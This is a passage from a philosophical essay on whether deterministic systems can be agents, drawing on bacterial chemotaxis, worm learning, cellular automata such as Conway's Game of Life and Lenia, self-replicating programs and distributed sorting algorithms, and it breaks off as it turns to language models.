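| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is the hardest of the three to define. An agent doesn't have to supply the energy for what it does, since a gliding bird uses the wind's. Statistical measures of influence don't help much either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way on the way down. The difference is that the diver's muscles changed her situation from standing on solid ground to falling freely. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as

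dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

where S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The system changes some of those conditions, p, during an interval T. None of the equations contains a random term. If F, G and H are ordinary functions, the present state and conditions allow only one next state, so a deterministic system can satisfy them.

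Norms need further explanation, because a bacterium can fail to find food in a way that a planet can't fail to obey gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues trace norms to a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together. Such a network lasts only under some conditions, so there is something it ought to do if it is to continue. An agent is a network of this kind that adjusts its interaction with its surroundings in ways that help maintain the network.

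The thermostat fails this test because its sensor and switch would last just as long if they were separated. The chess program fails because its continued existence doesn't depend on the moves it makes. Two processes could form a network if they sustained each other, but even a billion logic gates would not form one otherwise. Barandiaran and colleagues consider life sufficient for agency but not necessary, since habits or patterns of brain activity might also form self-sustaining networks. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) traces the idea from protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

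Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, sets a stricter condition: an agent must manufacture itself. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats. These fold and assemble properly only in the right internal chemistry, and they form the membrane and transport proteins that maintain that chemistry. The cell's basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep this cycle going. Jaeger argues that an algorithm, including a language model, gets its goals from the people who write, train or use it. He writes that "agency is not a matter of size or scale" and rejects the idea that enough computing power would make a difference.

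Jaeger's definition of an algorithm allows steps chosen by chance, so a random number generator wouldn't make the chess program an agent. He excludes designs that separate software from the hardware that runs it. He also says that organisms behave in ways nobody could foresee, even in principle, and that the laws governing a cell's chemistry don't fully determine how it builds itself. But those are further claims about organisms, and a deterministic machine that made and replaced all its own parts would still be manufacturing itself.

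He concedes that programs can imitate self-manufacture, since some cellular automata copy themselves and some formal languages let operations rewrite the program's rules. But he thinks such a simulation would remain incomplete, and it would still run on hardware it hadn't built. He adds that an organism must work to stay alive, whereas we can store an algorithm and reload it indefinitely. However, laboratories routinely freeze *E. coli* for years and then revive it, which weakens this contrast.

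It is also unclear why an agent's goal must come from inside the agent. A nurse who follows a doctor's instructions is acting, even though the doctor chose the goal. Jaeger could answer that the nurse has her own reasons for following them, such as wanting the patient to recover, and that a program has none. This is a plausible reason to think that nothing matters to the program, but a less convincing reason to think that it doesn't act toward a goal, because a search for winning moves works the same way whoever set the target.

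### Rules that change with use

Kagan and colleagues sort systems by how their output R depends on their input I:

| Class | Equation |
|---|---|
| I, reactive | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) |
| II, with memory | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) |
| III, adaptive | R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t, with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t) |

The term ε is random error with an average of zero, and it can be zero throughout. In Class I, the system only scales its input by α, which may drift over time, but not in response to the input. In Class II, a fixed transformation T can reshape the input and discard information. In Class III, the system's own response changes the transformation, according to a rule G. Kagan and colleagues argue that agency requires Class III, but they don't think Class III is enough.

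They put a Rube Goldberg machine in Class I "no matter the complexity". In such a machine, a ball might roll into a lever that tips a bucket, and so on. Another thousand levers would make the chain longer, but the machine would still follow a fixed sequence, so a system can't reach this threshold just by growing.

Thermostats are harder to classify. Kagan and colleagues list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but engineers use both names for a device that switches heating fully on or fully off. The worked example for Class I doesn't help, because a thermostat has to respond to the temperature, and in the example a clock raises and lowers the gain at regular intervals whatever the input, as in a heater on a timer.

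The thermostat that turns a heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C belongs in Class II by their equations. In Class I, anyone who knows the gain can subtract the error and recover the input from the output. But this thermostat turns the heater on at both 5 °C and 15 °C, so nobody could tell from its output which of the two temperatures it was. At 20 °C, its output also depends on whether the heater was already on. Many Rube Goldberg machines would also move to Class II, since the last bucket may tip the same way however hard someone pushed the ball, but they would not reach Class III.

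Kagan and colleagues also say that a thermostat stays in Class I if it adjusts its own threshold, but this can contradict their equations. Suppose a heater comes on when the room is below a threshold θ. After each step with the heater on, θ falls by one degree, and after each step with it off, θ rises by one. If θ starts at 20 and an experimenter holds the room at 18 °C, then:

| Step | θ | Heater |
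|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | On |
| 2 | 19 | On |
| 3 | 18 | Off |
| 4 | 19 | On |
| 5 | 18 | Off |

Each response by this thermostat changes the rule for its next response, as the equations for Class III require. The thermostat is deterministic and needs to store only one number, but it meets this condition, which a Rube Goldberg machine of any size fails.

Kagan and colleagues' own example of Class III is also deterministic. It is based on a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. An ordinary memristor is in Class II. The adaptive version adds slow feedback, so that the device tracks averages of its recent activity and adjusts its sensitivity and baseline towards set targets. They simulated both devices under a repeating wave and plotted the current against the voltage. The ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop, while the adaptive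 one's loop gradually shifted.

However, the line between Class II and Class III depends on what we count as the rule. We can say that the adjusting thermostat changes its rule whenever θ changes, or that θ is part of its state and it always follows one rule, which is to compare the temperature with θ and then move θ. Kagan and colleagues describe the ordinary memristor in the second way. Its resistance changes with use, but they call its transformation fixed because the equations for those changes stay the same. The equations of the adaptive version also stay the same. If we count everything a deterministic program stores as part of its state, its complete rule never changes. This threshold therefore depends on a choice of description, even though Kagan and colleagues wanted agency to be independent of the observer's perspective.

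### Models, persistence and internal control

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, require much less. They define an agent as a system that processes information, models its surroundings and uses the model in later interactions. Sorting inputs into categories counts as modelling. More complex agents have feedback between their models, store a history of past patterns, or construct situations they have never encountered.

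On this account, a system needs some internal structure that connects at least two degrees of freedom, or independent ways its state can vary. Barzegar and colleagues call the step from elementary to complex systems an "agency threshold", above which agency comes in degrees. They suggest that four electrons could have enough structure to model their environment. Even a single electron might qualify if it could categorise its interactions by its position and spin, though they admit this is counterintuitive.

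They don't discuss determinism, but nothing in their definition rules it out. A thermostat easily qualifies, because it sorts temperatures and uses the result to control the heater. Of these accounts, theirs comes closest to a threshold based on a count, because it requires at least two degrees of freedom. This is only a minimum, since a litre of air has vastly more and doesn't model anything. Whether a system meets it also depends on how we describe the system. An atom may meet it if we treat it as a collection of particles, but not as a single unit.

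The biologist Daniel McShea looks for persistence and plasticity in behaviour. A system shows persistence if it returns to its path after a disturbance, and plasticity if it can find that path from different starting points. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, give the example of a dung beetle taking its ball away from the pile so that other beetles can't steal it. The beetle keeps going over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. It steers by polarised light from the sky, and beetles wearing shields that blocked their view upwards couldn't find their way from the pile.

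Babcock and McShea treat persistence and plasticity as marks of goal-directedness, and they think even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed. In their view, an agent must also direct itself from within, through larger internal structures that guide smaller ones, as a pattern of brain activity might guide the centres that control its muscles. Someone who swims out to sea to escape noisy children is directing the movement, whereas a swimmer carried out by a current is moving toward an end without directing the movement.

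Babcock and McShea also explain why determinism is compatible with agency. In a deterministic world, someone who throws dice determines how they land but doesn't control the result. If she could control it, she would be an agent with respect to the dice, even if her decisions were just as determined. Babcock and McShea borrow a definition of control that Dennett attributes to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in which A controls B if changes in A reliably produce changes in B. Chance makes this connection less reliable, so by this definition it usually reduces control.

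Babcock and McShea propose that agency tends to increase with the number of nested levels inside a system and the number of such hierarchies working side by side. On their account, a rock has almost no agency, a bacterium has a little, a beetle has more and a person has much more. A hurricane also has some, because its rotating winds direct its eye. They do not present this as a measurement, and they have no unit for comparing one deep hierarchy with ten shallow ones.

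They also accept that a bacterium has more agency away from food than when it follows a food trail, because outside conditions control it less there, even though it swims aimlessly and eventually starves. This doesn't fit their definition of control very well, because if the bacterium changes direction at random, nothing inside it reliably controls which way it goes next.

### How *E. coli* compares the present with the past

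An *E. coli* cell swims by rotating six to eight long filaments called flagella. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, when the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell along a fairly straight run that lasts about a second. When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second and ends up facing a new direction. Collisions with surrounding molecules can also turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds, so it can't hold a course for long.

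The cell can't control the direction of its next run, but it can change when it tumbles. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* describes the result as a biased random walk. If the concentration of an attractant rises as the cell swims, its runs tend to last longer, so on average it moves towards the source. This requires the cell to detect whether the concentration is rising, which it could in principle do by comparing the concentrations at its front and back, or the current concentration with an earlier one.

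Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, distinguished between these possibilities in *Salmonella*, a related bacterium. They moved cells suddenly from one uniform concentration of attractant to another, so the concentration was the same at the front and back of each cell. A sudden drop made the cells tumble, and a sudden rise made them swim more smoothly than usual. The cells must therefore have been responding to the change in concentration over time.

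Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg measured how far back in time the comparison reaches in *E. coli*. Segall's doctoral thesis on *E. coli* chemotaxis describes how he attached cells to a surface by a single flagellum, so that the motor turned the whole cell body, and used a fine pipette to release brief pulses of attractant or repellent. The cells began to respond within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. In *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986), the three researchers reported that the cells gave positive weight to the past second and negative weight to the three seconds before it.

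As a rough illustration, suppose a cell detects average concentrations of 10, 11, 12 and 13 over four successive seconds. The latest reading minus the average of the previous three is 13 − 11 = +2, so the cell tends to keep going. If the readings are 13, 12, 11 and 10, the difference is −2 and it tumbles sooner. If the concentration is steady, whether at 10 or 1,000, the difference is zero. A deterministic circuit with a few stored values could make the same comparison.

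NWO-I's *Dynamics of a microbe's memory revealed by light* (2010) explains that the cell stores its record of the past in chemical modifications of its receptor proteins. When an attractant binds to the receptors, it quickly lowers the activity of an attached enzyme, CheA, which makes the cell less likely to tumble. Two other enzymes, CheR and CheB, add and remove methyl groups on the receptors, which slowly returns CheA to its usual activity. Because the number of methyl groups takes several seconds to adjust, it reflects conditions a few seconds earlier.

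Segall and his co-authors also tested mutants that couldn't add or remove methyl groups. These cells still responded to the past second but no longer compared it with the seconds before. After a small change in concentration, they failed to adapt over periods of up to 12 seconds. Disabling just two of *E. coli*'s more than 4,000 genes removes the cell's short-term memory.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured how much information the cells obtain. They used fluorescent proteins to follow how single cells responded to small steps up and down in the concentration of aspartate, an attractant. They also recorded how CheA's activity fluctuated when the concentration stayed constant. A typical cell gets only about 0.01 bits per second in a gradient a centimetre long, so it takes about 100 seconds, or some ninety runs, to gather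 one bit. It still climbs the gradient at close to the highest speed that this much information allows.

The random arrival of molecules at an *E. coli* cell limits how much it can learn about a chemical gradient, but the cell learns far less than that limit allows. In very shallow gradients, the cells captured at most about 1.4 per cent of the available information. Most of the loss came from noise in their own signalling.

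Chance therefore both helps and hinders the bacterium. Random tumbles help because the cell can't tell which direction would be better and has to try another. Mitchell could reasonably cite this as a case of an organism making use of randomness, although a pseudo-random generator would work as well. Noise in the signalling makes the cell worse at finding food. If an undetermined future made the bacterium an agent, there would be no reason to expect these two kinds of noise to differ in their effects, but only the random tumbling helps it reach its goal.

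*E. coli* satisfies the conditions for agency set by Barandiaran and colleagues, who use it as their main example. They point out that it has no information about where it is or how far it has moved, only about how a concentration changes as it swims. Its place in Kagan and colleagues' classes is harder to determine. The receptors' activity affects their methylation, which then changes how they respond. The cell is in Class III if we treat methylation as part of its rule, and in Class II if we treat methylation as memory.

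### A slime mould and a worm

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with many nuclei and no neurons. It spreads over surfaces in search of food and leaves a trail of slime. In 2012, Chris Reid, Tanya Latty, Audrey Dussutour and Madeleine Beekman placed slime moulds in a dish where a U-shaped barrier separated them from sugar. To reach the sugar, the slime moulds had to stop heading straight for it and go round the barrier, as William James's Romeo goes round his wall.

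On clean agar, 96 per cent of the *Physarum* slime moulds reached the food. When the agar was already coated with slime, only 33 per cent did. *Physarum* normally avoids slime, so its trail works as a memory outside its body and keeps it from searching the same dead end again. With slime everywhere, it could no longer use its trail to tell where it had been. A deterministic machine could also follow the rule "follow the sugar, but avoid slime".

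The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long, and its common hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons. Yun Zhang, Hang Lu and Cornelia Bargmann showed in 2005 that it can learn which bacteria make it ill. They put adult worms on a harmful strain of *Pseudomonas* for four hours, then let them choose between the smell of that strain and the smell of harmless bacteria. These worms avoided the harmful strain much more than worms that had never encountered it. The exposure increased serotonin in a single pair of sensory neurons, and worms that lacked a particular serotonin receptor didn't learn properly. The worms' response to a smell changed because of what happened after they ate, which is a much clearer case of an adaptive rule than a thermostat with a moving threshold.

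These experiments give some support to the idea that agency increases with the number of components. *E. coli* uses a record covering a few seconds, whereas the worm can change its preferences over hours. But how the organisms rank depends on what we count. *Physarum* and *E. coli* both have one cell and no neurons, although *Physarum* is vastly larger and can find its way round a barrier. The three experiments also set different tasks, and the organisms differ in far more than size, so the comparison can't show that the number of components caused the differences in ability. Disabling particular parts is more informative, because in both *E. coli* and the worm, a tiny change to a specific part removed an ability while leaving nearly everything else in place.

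A boundary at a fixed number of neurons would have strange results. Male *C. elegans* have more than 380, including many for mating that hermaphrodites lack. If the threshold were 350, the males would be agents and the hermaphrodites wouldn't, even though both seek food and avoid harm. Steward has similar difficulty deciding where to draw her line among animals.

### The heap paradox

The composition argument, that n + 1 equations can't make an agent if n equations don't, resembles an ancient puzzle usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that a million grains aren't a heap either.

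The same reasoning works in reverse. A person with tens of billions of neurons is an agent. If losing one neuron never stops someone from being an agent, then a person who has lost every neuron, one at a time, is still an agent. Adding components one at a time seems to show that nothing is an agent. Both arguments assume that one component never makes a difference. That assumption must be false somewhere, even if nobody can say where, so the composition argument can't rely on it.

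One response is that agency comes in degrees. Suppose we remove a million components from a system, and each removal reduces its agency by a millionth. No single removal makes a noticeable difference, but together they take its agency from 1 to 0. This fits well with the account of Babcock and McShea, who argue that biological properties generally vary continuously. Even the boundary of an individual can be unclear, since an ant colony may be the agent in some of the things its ants do. But without a scale for agency, it means little to say that a system is 0.4 of an agent, and there is no reason to suppose that each component contributes equally.

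Other philosophers defend a sharp line, including Timothy Williamson, who argues that vague words like "heap" have exact boundaries that we can't discover. His view preserves the logical principle that every statement is either true or false, but it is hard to see how our use of the word could make 10,000 grains a heap and 9,999 not. The case for a sharp line is stronger when the threshold depends on organisation, because gradual changes in a system can have abrupt effects.

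Suppose a cell loses 10 per cent of its working parts every hour and makes new ones in proportion to the number it has. If it makes 11 per cent, the number grows by 1 per cent an hour, and after 100 hours it has about 2.7 times as many parts. If it makes 9 per cent, only 37 per cent of the original number remain after 100 hours, and the number is still falling. The production rate can vary smoothly, but there is a sharp threshold at 10 per cent, below which the cell can't maintain itself. This rule is deterministic, and the threshold is the same whether the cell starts with a thousand parts or a billion.

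This gives some support to Barandiaran and colleagues' yes-or-no answers, but the line marks survival rather than agency. A candle flame, too, either sustains itself or goes out. An agent would also have to adjust to its surroundings, which it can do more or less effectively. Self-maintenance could therefore have a sharp threshold while agency above it varies by degree, much as Barzegar and colleagues propose. However, their threshold of two degrees of freedom is far too low to separate agents from everything else.

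A count of parts can still be a useful marker of the threshold within one kind of design. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium with only 473 genes that could grow and divide in a rich laboratory medium. They had removed nearly every gene it could do without, so removing many more would have left it unable to maintain itself. But the minimum depends on the nutrients in the medium and how the cell is built, and 473 genes picked at random from *E. coli* would almost certainly not make a living cell.

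## Experiments in simulated worlds

Nobody knows every rule that governs an *E. coli* cell, so someone who doubts that deterministic systems can act may suspect that the cell contains some undiscovered indeterminism. In a simulation, the programmers wrote every rule. They can record each step and rerun the world with more cells or a different starting state. Many simulations use random numbers, but these usually come from a pseudo-random generator, which is itself deterministic. An agent that appeared in such a world would be part of a deterministic system. Steward would deny that such a world could contain an agent, and no simulation can refute her. But simulations can show which of the abilities that others count as agency need an open future.

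### Five cells that travel

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of them on or off and each with eight neighbours. All the cells change together at every step, by two rules:

- A cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off.
- A cell that is off comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, and otherwise stays off.

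The best-known pattern is the glider, which has five cells on:

| Row | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | · ● · · | · · · · | · · · · | · · · · | · · · · |
| 2 | · · ● · | ● · ● · | · · ● · | · ● · · | · · ● · |
| 3 | ● ● ● · | · ● ● · | ● · ● · | · · ● ● | · · · ● |
| 4 | · · · · | · ● · · | · ● ● · | · ● ● · | · ● ● ● |

At the start, the top cell has only one neighbour on, so it turns off. The cell at the left end of row 2 has three neighbours on, so it turns on. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. LifeWiki's *Spaceship* uses that name for any pattern that returns to its first state in a different place.

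A glider can't go around obstacles, although it looks as if it is heading somewhere. If it hits a block of four cells, the collision usually moves or destroys the block, and no glider comes out.

Larger arrangements can compute. Streams of gliders can work as the signals in logic gates, and Paul Rendell has built a universal Turing machine in Life, so the chess program could run there with enough cells. Patterns can also build other patterns. According to *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life*, Paul Chapman made a prototype constructor in 2004 that reads its instructions from a tape. *Everything in Conway's Game of Life can be constructed from 15 gliders* (2022) reports that 15 gliders are enough to make any pattern that gliders can make.

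Fifteen gliders have only 75 live cells in total. The instructions are in the distances between the gliders, which can take millions of binary digits to write down. We could therefore learn almost nothing about what a pattern can do by counting its live cells. There are also patterns that no constructor can build. Esolang, a wiki about unusual programming languages, lists one that fits in a box of 60 by 53 cells and can exist only if it was already there one step earlier.

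### Steering a grid from one corner

Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, asked how much of a simulated world a small part of it could control. Suppose a grid has 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ cells. We choose the starting state of a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ square in one corner, which is one cell in every 10²⁰, and all the other cells start in random states. Can we choose the square's starting state so that the whole grid looks like a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps?

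Life is deterministic, so with given surroundings, each starting state of the corner leads to one final state of the grid. The grid has vastly more states than the corner, so most final states can't be reached, and Flint asks only for something close to a simple picture. A reader pointed out that the rest of the grid might be empty except for an upside-down copy of the corner in the opposite corner. The grid would then stay symmetrical for ever and could never form a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Flint therefore requires success for only 99 per cent of possible surroundings.

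One way to succeed might be to build an AI in the corner, with sensors, hypotheses about its surroundings and a means of moving and growing. Flint's "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself must perceive, think and act much as an AI would. Flint doesn't count an exploding star, though it also affects a huge region, because it can't arrange matter into a shape of our choosing.

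Several people who commented on *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* thought that a fixed routine would be enough, and that the pattern carrying it out wouldn't need any intelligence, though finding the routine might take a great deal. A random region soon settles into "ash", a scatter of small patterns that stay still or repeat. About 2.87% of its cells are live, according to LifeWiki's *Soup*. Ash is much the same everywhere, so if someone found a way to clear it and draw in the cleared space, the same steps could work across the whole grid.

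This is a good objection to the word "AI" but a weaker one to "agent", because a fixed routine can still detect a problem and correct it. In *Life inside the game of life*, a discussion among people who build Life patterns, one contributor sketches a machine that clears space using the kind of feedback a thermostat uses to control temperature. The machine sets off a small reaction beside each place it needs to be empty. If a glider comes back on time, the place is clear; otherwise, the machine goes back to clearing.

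Nobody has shown that such a machine would work. Another contributor fired single gliders into ash at regular intervals. At one glider every 200 steps, it took about 20 gliders on average to lengthen the path through the ash by one cell, and some paths reached 10,000 cells. Some ash patterns, called eaters, absorb gliders without changing, and sometimes the debris grows back towards the source. Attempts to clear wider paths failed. When someone else fired gliders along twenty adjacent lanes, the collisions made more ash than they removed. The machine wouldn't have to work every time, since one that copied itself would still spread if it succeeded more often than it failed. Dave Greene, who has worked on Life for many years, wrote after further experiments in October 2021 that the technology "isn't entirely proven yet" but looked much more likely than it had a year before.

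Flint's criterion also separates influence from agency as most people understand it. In the discussion, Flint groups trees and bacteria with people, because they start small and reshape large regions, and groups driverless cars and Mars rovers with armchairs. The chess program would also belong with the armchairs because it doesn't spread, even though it pursues a goal.

The larger the random part of the grid, the more likely it is to contain any particular pattern. A pattern of *n* cells has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of appearing at any given place, and the grid has about 10⁶⁰ places, so we should expect to find it somewhere if *n* is below log₂ 10⁶⁰, or about 199. That is roughly a square of 14 by 14 cells. If the smallest agent in Life needed a billion cells, a random grid would probably need something like 2 to the power of a billion cells to contain one. A large enough random grid will contain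 agents, if Life allows them, because it has room for every arrangement of cells, but nearly all of it will still be ash.

### Creatures found by search

Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life in which each cell holds a number between 0 and 1. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) searched Lenia for patterns that could move among obstacles without falling apart. They used a grid of 256 by 256 cells. At every step, each of ten rules converted a weighted sum of the cells around a given cell into an amount of growth or decay, and the program added these amounts to the cell's value. The rules were deterministic and were specified by 132 numbers in total.

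Most settings of those numbers produce patterns that vanish or fill the grid. Each search began with 40 random settings and then went through 120 rounds like this:

1. Pick a target position, usually a little beyond those that earlier patterns had reached.
2. Find the stored setting whose pattern had come closest to it.
3. Adjust the rules and the starting pattern to reduce the distance between where the pattern is after 50 steps and where it should be, with obstacles in random places. In four rounds out of five, make some random changes first.
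4. Test the result on 20 arrangements of obstacles and store it.

The team then tested each surviving pattern in 50 worlds, each with 24 obstacles, for 2,000 steps. A pattern passed a run if an automatic check found a single coherent shape at the end, and it counted as a "sensorimotor agent" if it moved and passed more than 95 per cent of its runs. Nine of the ten searches found at least one such agent. Of 1,600 settings, 486 gave moving patterns, and 261 of those qualified. Choosing settings at random, with the same amount of computing, gave 30 moving patterns in 117,000 attempts, and 20 of those patterns qualified.

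The fair comparison is 261 against 20, since both methods used about 117,000 runs. It may slightly overstate the search's advantage, because each round starts from an earlier success, so many of the 261 are probably closely related. Both methods used the same grid and the same number of rules, so selection can explain the difference but size can't. The search found less robust patterns when the team left out the obstacles.

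Hamon and colleagues also changed the size of the creatures. Shrunken versions, with far fewer cells, still moved and survived obstacles, and some began to die only at 0.15 of the original scale. Enlarged versions behaved much like the originals. The best creatures also coped with obstacles they had not met during the search, with cells that updated at random times, and with moderate noise, though fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. So the creatures needed neither randomness nor a particular number of cells, although below some number they had too few to hold their shape.

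The researchers chose the target positions, and a finished creature contains no record of them. Whatever its surroundings, it grows at the front, dies away at the back and repairs its shape after a collision. If someone changed the rules of its world, the creature couldn't adjust, but another search might find a creature that could survive there. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, the agent would therefore be the search together with the creature it produced, just as it would be the thermostat together with its designers.

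### Programs that copy themselves

Unlike the Lenia researchers, who decided what counted as success, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) set no goal in *Computational Life*. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are commands, which move two pointers, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or mark the ends of a loop. In each round, or epoch, the computer joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as one program and separates them again. The programs can overwrite themselves and each other, so both may come out changed.

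In about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. In one run that the team traced byte by byte, the first copier appeared at about epoch 2,355. One typical copier is a short loop that copies a byte into the neighbouring program, moves one pointer right and the other left, and repeats. This writes the program backwards, but the copy works because the program reads the same in both directions.

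The default runs also changed 0.024 per cent of the bytes at random. Without these mutations, takeovers were about as common. The team then fixed the order of the pairings as well, so that nothing was random after the start. About half of these runs ended in a takeover, so takeovers did not require an undetermined future.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other. Two years later, two of the researchers revised this view with other colleagues. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a copier when it first appears, even if it never spreads, and counted how many programs they had to test to find one:

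| Source of the programs | Programs tested per copier |
|---|---|
| Programs running on each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 counted among the commands | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program apart. Random changes can therefore find copiers faster than interaction, but only with help from someone who knows what a copier needs. When Knierim and colleagues mutated 1 per cent of the bytes at a time and made every byte equally likely, they had to test 440 million programs for each copier they found, far more than with interaction. A takeover still requires interaction, because a program that never meets another has nowhere to put its copy.

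A larger soup is more likely to contain a copier at the start. If one random program in 29 million is a copier, a soup of 131,072 programs has about a 0.45 per cent chance of containing one, while a soup of 29 million would contain one on average. Running a soup for longer also makes a copier more likely to appear, because more programs are tried. Once a copier is established, the number of epochs it needs to take over at least half of a well-mixed soup grows only with the logarithm of the soup's size.

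The team also used SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can carry out any computation. No copiers appeared, even after billions of executions, though a copier the researchers wrote by hand often took over when they added it. The shortest copier they wrote was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, and they suspect that even 25 bytes is too long to arise by chance. The ability to carry out any computation is evidently not the threshold even for copying.

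The designers influenced the outcome somewhat by including a command for copying. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts such experiments with older cellular automata, in which the rule is simple and general and the machinery for copying lies in the arrangement of the cells. But the designers did not direct the programs to use the command. In a version based on a real processor, the Z80, later copiers with a better method repeatedly displaced earlier ones.

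This is good evidence that something like natural selection can begin without a goal, but weaker evidence of agency, because the typical copier ignores the program it is joined to and does the same thing every time, much as a flame spreads to whatever will burn. Selection might eventually produce programs that adjust what they do to their surroundings.

### Numbers that sort themselves

In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) make a stronger claim about a much smaller system. They gave each of 100 numbers in a row its own copy of a sorting rule. In the simplest version, based on bubble sort, a number swaps places with its neighbour if the two are in the wrong order. The rules were deterministic, but the starting order was random. Each number also ran as a separate thread of a Python program, so the order of the moves may have depended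 on how the computer scheduled the threads.

The rows sorted themselves and coped better with damage than ordinary sorting programs, in which one controller moves everything. When three numbers could no longer start a move but could still be pushed by others, bubble sort left an average of 2.64 numbers out of order. Both approaches sorted the same hundred numbers, so the improvement came from spreading the decisions among the numbers, which is a change in organisation and not in size.

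The most striking claim is that the rows showed delayed gratification, the ability Watson emphasises, by becoming less sorted for a while in order to get round a frozen number. Zhang and colleagues measure "sortedness" as the share of numbers that are larger than the one on their left, with the first always included. Here is bubble sort on four numbers, none of them frozen:

| Row | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
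|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so the row scores (50 − 25)/25 = 1 for delayed gratification. But the last column shows steady progress, because each swap in bubble sort puts one pair in the right order and leaves the order of all other pairs unchanged, even when some numbers are frozen. The row takes no detour if we count all pairs, and appears to take one only because sortedness compares only neighbours.

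The researchers anticipated part of this problem. They point out that a random walker also goes backwards sometimes, and they checked whether backtracking increased when there was something to get round. It did increase, with the average score for bubble sort rising from 0.24 with no frozen numbers to 0.37 with three. The damage therefore does affect the order of the swaps, but the rule still never allows a loss for the sake of a later gain. Romeo, by contrast, moves away from Juliet on any reasonable measure of distance when he goes round the wall.

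They also mixed numbers that followed different rules and found that those with the same rule tended to cluster for a time, although no number had information about which rule another was following. With bubble sort and selection sort, the share of neighbours from the same group peaked at 0.72, compared with 0.65 when both groups followed the same rule. The most likely explanation, which the researchers themselves suggest, is that the selection sort numbers reach their places early and end up together, because selection sort needs fewer than half as many swaps. Such clustering would not require the numbers to have any preference for neighbours with the same rule.

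### Reading goals into shapes

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle. Nearly all the students described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, hid and fought. A Lenia creature squeezing past an obstacle can prompt the same reaction, and so can a row of numbers that seems to take a detour. Dennett's intentional stance would allow such descriptions where they help us predict behavior, but the students' responses show that people use them before checking whether they help.

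Zhang and colleagues reply that assuming a simple system has no goals can also be a mistake, because someone who assumes this won't look for goals and may miss abilities that an experiment would reveal. They are right that we should test systems instead of judging them by their parts. But the result depends on the test, and theirs gave a high score to a sorting rule that only compares two numbers at a time.

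The objection applies less to the Lenia study, because a program decided which patterns had survived and compared them with patterns from a random search, so an observer's imagination can't explain the difference between 20 successes and 261. But the program checked whether a creature kept its shape and moved, not whether it was trying to get anywhere, and Hamon and colleagues acknowledge that some of their analyses are subjective. A raindrop running down a window also bends round a speck of dirt and stays in one piece. The creature does more than the raindrop, since it regrows parts that are cut off, but the tests didn't check whether it resumed its course after an obstacle turned it aside, as the dung beetle does.

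A better test would try to give a pattern a new target. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Vika and Kumar call this retargetability and distinguish it from robustness, the ability to reach the same result despite disturbances. Hamon and colleagues got a creature to follow a moving disc across the grid, but they had to add a rule to the world that made the disc attract the creature.

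## What happens as neural networks grow

Unlike the Lenia creature, a language model can take a new target from a typed sentence. It is also a very large system of equations, and companies have spent years making such systems larger. Researchers can therefore compare small networks with large ones, although larger models usually also differ in their training and tools.

### What the network computes and what the program adds

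A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through layers of multiplication, addition and simple nonlinear steps. The multipliers are its parameters, or weights. Training sets their values, which normally stay fixed afterwards. At the end, every possible next token i has a score z_i, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

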